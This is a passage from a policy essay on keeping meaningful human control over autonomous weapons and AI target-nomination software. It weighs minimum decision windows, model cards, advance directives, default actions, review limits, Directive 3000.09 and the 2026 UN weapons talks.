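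ARI concedes that if China or Russia fielded weapons that engage at machine speed, an American five-second delay would be a disadvantage. It replies that US forces already face delays from slow data links, but a legal minimum could add to them. The objection is serious when machines fight machines, such as when two groups of drones meet and the first to fire destroys the other, but it is weak for a planned strike on a building. The waiver is meant to cover fights between machines, but a commander who expected a fast enemy might waive the rule for a whole campaign, and Congress would only receive a notice.

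A minimum window preserves the supervisor's ability to change the outcome. As ARI acknowledges, it makes understanding possible but does not ensure it. ARI reports no trial of the five-second rule. A useful trial would give operators windows of 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds, plant errors among the recommendations, and count both the errors operators caught and the real threats they let through.

ARI's second proposal would not slow a battle, though it could delay the purchase of weapons. Before awarding a contract, the Pentagon would require a "model card", a document listing the software's training data, the conditions in which it has worked, its known failures and the uses it is unsuitable for. ARI gives the example of Maven, whose image-recognition software was trained mainly on pictures of the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added local images. A supervisor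 who knew that would have reason to doubt the software's labels, even those given with high confidence. An investigator could also use the card to show what the commander had known about the software's limits.

### Decisions made in advance

If a weapon must act faster than anyone can think, people can still decide beforehand where, for how long, against what and how many times it may attack. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes earlier work in which the UN expert group called for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations. Such limits do not slow the weapon until it reaches one of them and has to stop and wait for someone to renew its permission.

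Limits on area and duration work by keeping the commander's judgement from going out of date. Suppose a commander has checked that an area contains no civilians, and that civilians then enter at random, at an average rate of r groups per square kilometre per hour. The chance that the area is still empty after t hours is

e^(−rAt)

where A is its size in square kilometres. With r = 0.5, an illustrative value, the results are:

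| Area | After 30 minutes | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 78% | 37% |
| 4 km² | 37% | 2% |

Halving the area helps as much as halving the time. In a real town, people would arrive in waves after a raid or at the end of a school day, so a commander who knew the place could choose much better hours than this formula suggests.

A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage without changing the machine's error rate. If 5% of a swarm's choices are wrong, a limit of ten attacks allows an average of 0.5 wrong attacks before someone has to look at the results, compared with 2.5 for a limit of fifty. The effectiveness of a limit on target types depends on how well the software recognises them, and the limit can be far too broad, as the Patriot's was in 2003.

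Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes recording decisions like these in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Practice can improve quick reactions, but Devitt argues that it can't speed up careful moral reasoning in the same way, so commanders should do that reasoning before the operation, without time pressure and with experts to consult.

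Commanders would first get to know the weapon through its development, exercises, trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down the simulation of a very fast system until people could work through each decision, including the probabilities involved, and speed up the simulation of a slow one, such as an underwater drone that cruises for weeks. For a swarm, they would run many simulations at full speed and use the spread of results to write guidance. The commander would then sign an explicit list of permitted actions. After an incident, lawyers could compare the weapon's behaviour with that list.

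The medical comparison is limited because nobody can check a commander's directive against the situation when a weapon acts in milliseconds, as a doctor can when reading a patient's directive at the bedside. The people near a target also had no say in the commander's directive, whereas the patient chose for themselves.

Whether earlier deliberation can replace judgement at the time depends on what has changed since. If planners foresaw the change and the weapon can detect it, a rule, such as C-RAM's protected sectors around friendly aircraft, may work better than a hurried person. If planners foresaw the change but the weapon can't detect it, as with a soldier trying to surrender, they can only keep the weapon away from places where the change is likely to happen. If nobody foresaw it, the directive contains no useful instruction. Devitt's own account of responsibility requires that a person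 could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, so the commander would bear little moral responsibility for an unforeseeable error.

Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can ever be predictable enough, and proposes a method without giving specific limits or test results. Researchers could test the method by having officers write directives for a simulated weapon, then introducing changes the officers had not been told to expect and counting how often the weapon stopped when it should. The method should give investigators a good record of what people intended. However, it relies on human understanding at an earlier stage, and people lose the power to stop an attack in the last seconds unless the commander also keeps a working veto.

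### When the supervisor does not answer

A weapon also needs a default action for when the supervisor does not respond in time. Holding fire, as under approval control, protects the supervisor's power to change the outcome, while attacking, as under veto control, preserves the speed of operations.

Let p be the probability that an unanswered recommendation is right, w the harm from a wrong attack and m the harm from a missed threat. Attacking by default does less harm on average if pm is greater than (1 − p)w, or

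p > w/(w + m)

If a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a missed threat, the recommendation has to be at least 91% likely to be right. If a missed threat is ten times as bad as a wrong attack, 9% is enough. This may be the case when a drone is heading for a crowded barracks and no crewed aircraft are in the sky.

Supervisors probably take longest over doubtful cases, so p should be the software's accuracy in the cases they don't answer in time, not its overall accuracy. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 attacks and is right about 950. The supervisor answers 800 of these recommendations in time, mostly easy ones, and the software is right about 784 of them. Of the 200 left unanswered, 166 are right and 34 wrong, so p is 83%. If a wrong attack is ten times as bad as a missed threat, attacking in all 200 cases would do as much harm as 340 missed threats. Refusing in all of them would miss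 166 threats, about half the harm. Using the overall accuracy of 95% for p would wrongly favor attacking by default.

A designer could also make the default depend on an object's speed and heading. If the supervisor has not responded, the weapon might attack an object that is heading for the base too fast to be a crewed aircraft, and refuse in all other cases. This rule fails if the radar error that caused a wrong label also makes the measured speed wrong. An enemy could also exploit the default by sending enough decoys to fill the supervisor's queue. Real threats could then get past a weapon that refuses by default, while a weapon that attacks by default could fire at whatever else is in the sky.

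Neither Rebensky's drone experiment nor Cummings and Mitchell's shows which default is better, because neither measured how many wrong attacks people stopped before a deadline. An experiment comparing both defaults, with hidden errors and a real deadline, would cost little by military standards.

### Sorting, limiting and sharing the work

Longer windows help little if too many cases arrive at once. Sorting cases by urgency and risk lets a force use the available time where it helps most. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose a command system for human-machine teams in which people adjust the degree of autonomy to the mission. The system can give the software more autonomy when a decision is urgent, and it requires more human involvement when a decision is dangerous. It also has compulsory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, displays that show how the software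 reached its result, and logs that an auditor can check.

Sorting can save a lot of time. A supervisor who receives four nominations a minute and wants to stay below 70% utilisation has 42 seconds to review them, or about ten seconds each. If three of the four are low-risk and need only a five-second check, the fourth can have 27 seconds. However, the sorting may repeat the targeting's errors, since software that confidently labels a helicopter as a rocket will probably also sort it as low-risk. Annett and Giordano do not say what should happen when a case is both dangerous and urgent, such as an apparent missile near a civilian air route, and they report no test of their system.

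**A limit on nominations** caps how many targets software may send to the available reviewers, which protects their understanding of each one. It suits planned strikes but not air defence. It may affect staffing more than tempo. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If each needed ten minutes of review, 30 people spending 70% of an eight-hour shift on reviews could examine them all. Ten people could examine about 340, roughly the average number of targets that US forces struck each day. A limit of 340 a day would have made planners choose which nominations to examine, but would have reduced strikes only by the number that reviewers rejected.

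Ten minutes per target is an assumption, and some targets would take hours to review. The main weakness of a limit is that the commander who wants more strikes can usually raise it. Queueing theory shows that a limit prevents a backlog, but the best evidence that it would improve judgement comes from patent examiners. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of targeting staff working with and without a limit.

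**A second reviewer** is the oldest of these remedies. If each reviewer catches 80% of wrong recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. But reviewers who look at the same screen will make some of the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the wrong recommendations look correct on the display, so neither reviewer catches them. Adding a second reviewer then cuts the share that gets through from 20% to about 11%, not 4%. At Minab, a second reviewer would probably have helped only by consulting a different source.

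If either reviewer can refuse an attack, the force also rejects more correct recommendations. When each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, together they refuse almost 10%. If the reviewers work in sequence, the second review adds its full length to the cycle. That hardly matters when planning takes a day, but there is no time for it in a ten-second engagement.

### Test cases and records

Planted errors measure whether supervisors are checking, and a force could also use the results to decide how fast it can safely operate. It would shorten the decision window in steps and stop when the catch rate fell below an agreed level. To distinguish reliably between a supervisor who catches 80% of errors and one who catches 60%, a tester needs about 80 planted errors at each window length. At 200 recommendations a day, with one in every hundred planted, that would take 40 days for each length. Testing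 in a simulator would take an afternoon or two, but the supervisor would know that nothing was at stake.

Keeping a good record hardly slows an engagement if the machine writes it. Requiring the supervisor to give reasons slows it more, because typing a sentence takes longer than many engagements. One compromise is to ask for reasons only when the supervisor refuses or hesitates, but this leaves quick approvals unexplained, and those are mostly what investigators of a wrong attack will want to understand. For planned strikes, the reviewer has time to record a reason for each approval.

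Devitt suggests logs that people can follow, which would skip long uneventful stretches and highlight changes, ambiguities, lost sensors and any use of force. That would help a supervisor returning to the screen. Investigators should also keep the full log, because the program that writes the summary might miss the same thing as the program that chose the target.

The UN talks have given record-keeping uneven attention. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants at a January 2026 meeting complained that the draft text no longer mentioned traceability, predictability or reliability. Without traceability, a state could comply with a rule on human control but be unable to show afterwards who had exercised that control.

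### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon last reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023, and that version was still current when ARI published its proposal in April 2026. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also has rules on testing, displays that trained operators can understand, and ways to switch the weapon off. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive sets no minimum time for a human decision and does not require a person to approve each attack.

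ARI objects that "appropriate" is too vague. A force could comply by having an operator approve a recommendation after a glance, or by having the weapon act without approval. The broad wording lets the same policy cover a gun that must fire within seconds and a drone that circles for hours, but it gives an investigator no standard for deciding whether three seconds was long enough.

The department's priorities have moved towards speed since it wrote the directive. ARI cites the department's January 2026 artificial intelligence strategy and Hegseth's call for adoption at "wartime speed". The directive is also only an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it or waive parts of it without a vote in Congress. This is ARI's best argument for a statute, regardless of the number the statute sets.

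### The UN review conference of November 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its expert group spent three years on a list of possible "elements" for an agreement and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN (2026) transcript. The review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with the elements.

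Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. A protocol would be legally binding on the states that joined it. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to his proposal. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the draft final document delegates approved gives the expert group a mandate to elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postpones the decision on its legal status until the drafting is finished.

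*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night of talks. Under the text on the screen at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

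The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward, while campaigners called it a diluted mandate. The change from the previous mandate partly supports both views. The expert group's earlier task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). The group may now write the instrument itself, but any single state can still block it, and states have not agreed that it will be binding.

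### Flexible judgement or binding limits

At the conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The practical argument for flexibility is that no single rule fits every weapon. A supervisor may have ten seconds to deal with a fast missile and a day to check a building, so a fixed minimum review time would be either too long for the missile or too short to be useful for the building. Detailed rules could also become outdated before enough states ratified them.

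Supporters of binding limits argue that existing law did not anticipate machines that choose targets. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led these supporters at the conference. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states that favour a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, had reported more than 70 states ready to negotiate in March. The two figures may not be comparable, since being open to negotiating is a weaker commitment than being ready to negotiate.

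The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is among the most influential supporters of a treaty. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. According to Devitt, the ICRC has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for effective supervision of the others, with the means to intervene and switch them off in time. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

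A treaty could partly answer the objection that enemies without a delay would have an advantage. A state that slows only its own weapons loses speed relative to its rivals, but if they accept the same limit, nobody gains an advantage. That depends on whether compliance can be checked, and a five-second delay is harder to check than a number of missiles because it is a software setting that an army could remove the night before an attack. A ban on weapons that target people, or a limit on how long a weapon may search, would be somewhat easier to check from the pattern of strikes and from wreckage, at least when the weapon's computer is unencrypted, as it was at Zaporizhzhia.

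Among these rules and proposals, only ARI's specifies a number of seconds. The US directive calls for "appropriate" judgement and the ICRC for "timely" intervention. The UN draft that Le Poidevin (2026) described in March calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which lets each state set the length of the decision window. The UN group's limits on duration apply to how long a weapon may operate, not how long a person has to decide.

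A binding treaty might also fail to cover much of the problem. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, defines autonomous weapons much as the US directive does. That definition excludes target-nomination software as long as a person approves each strike, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds.
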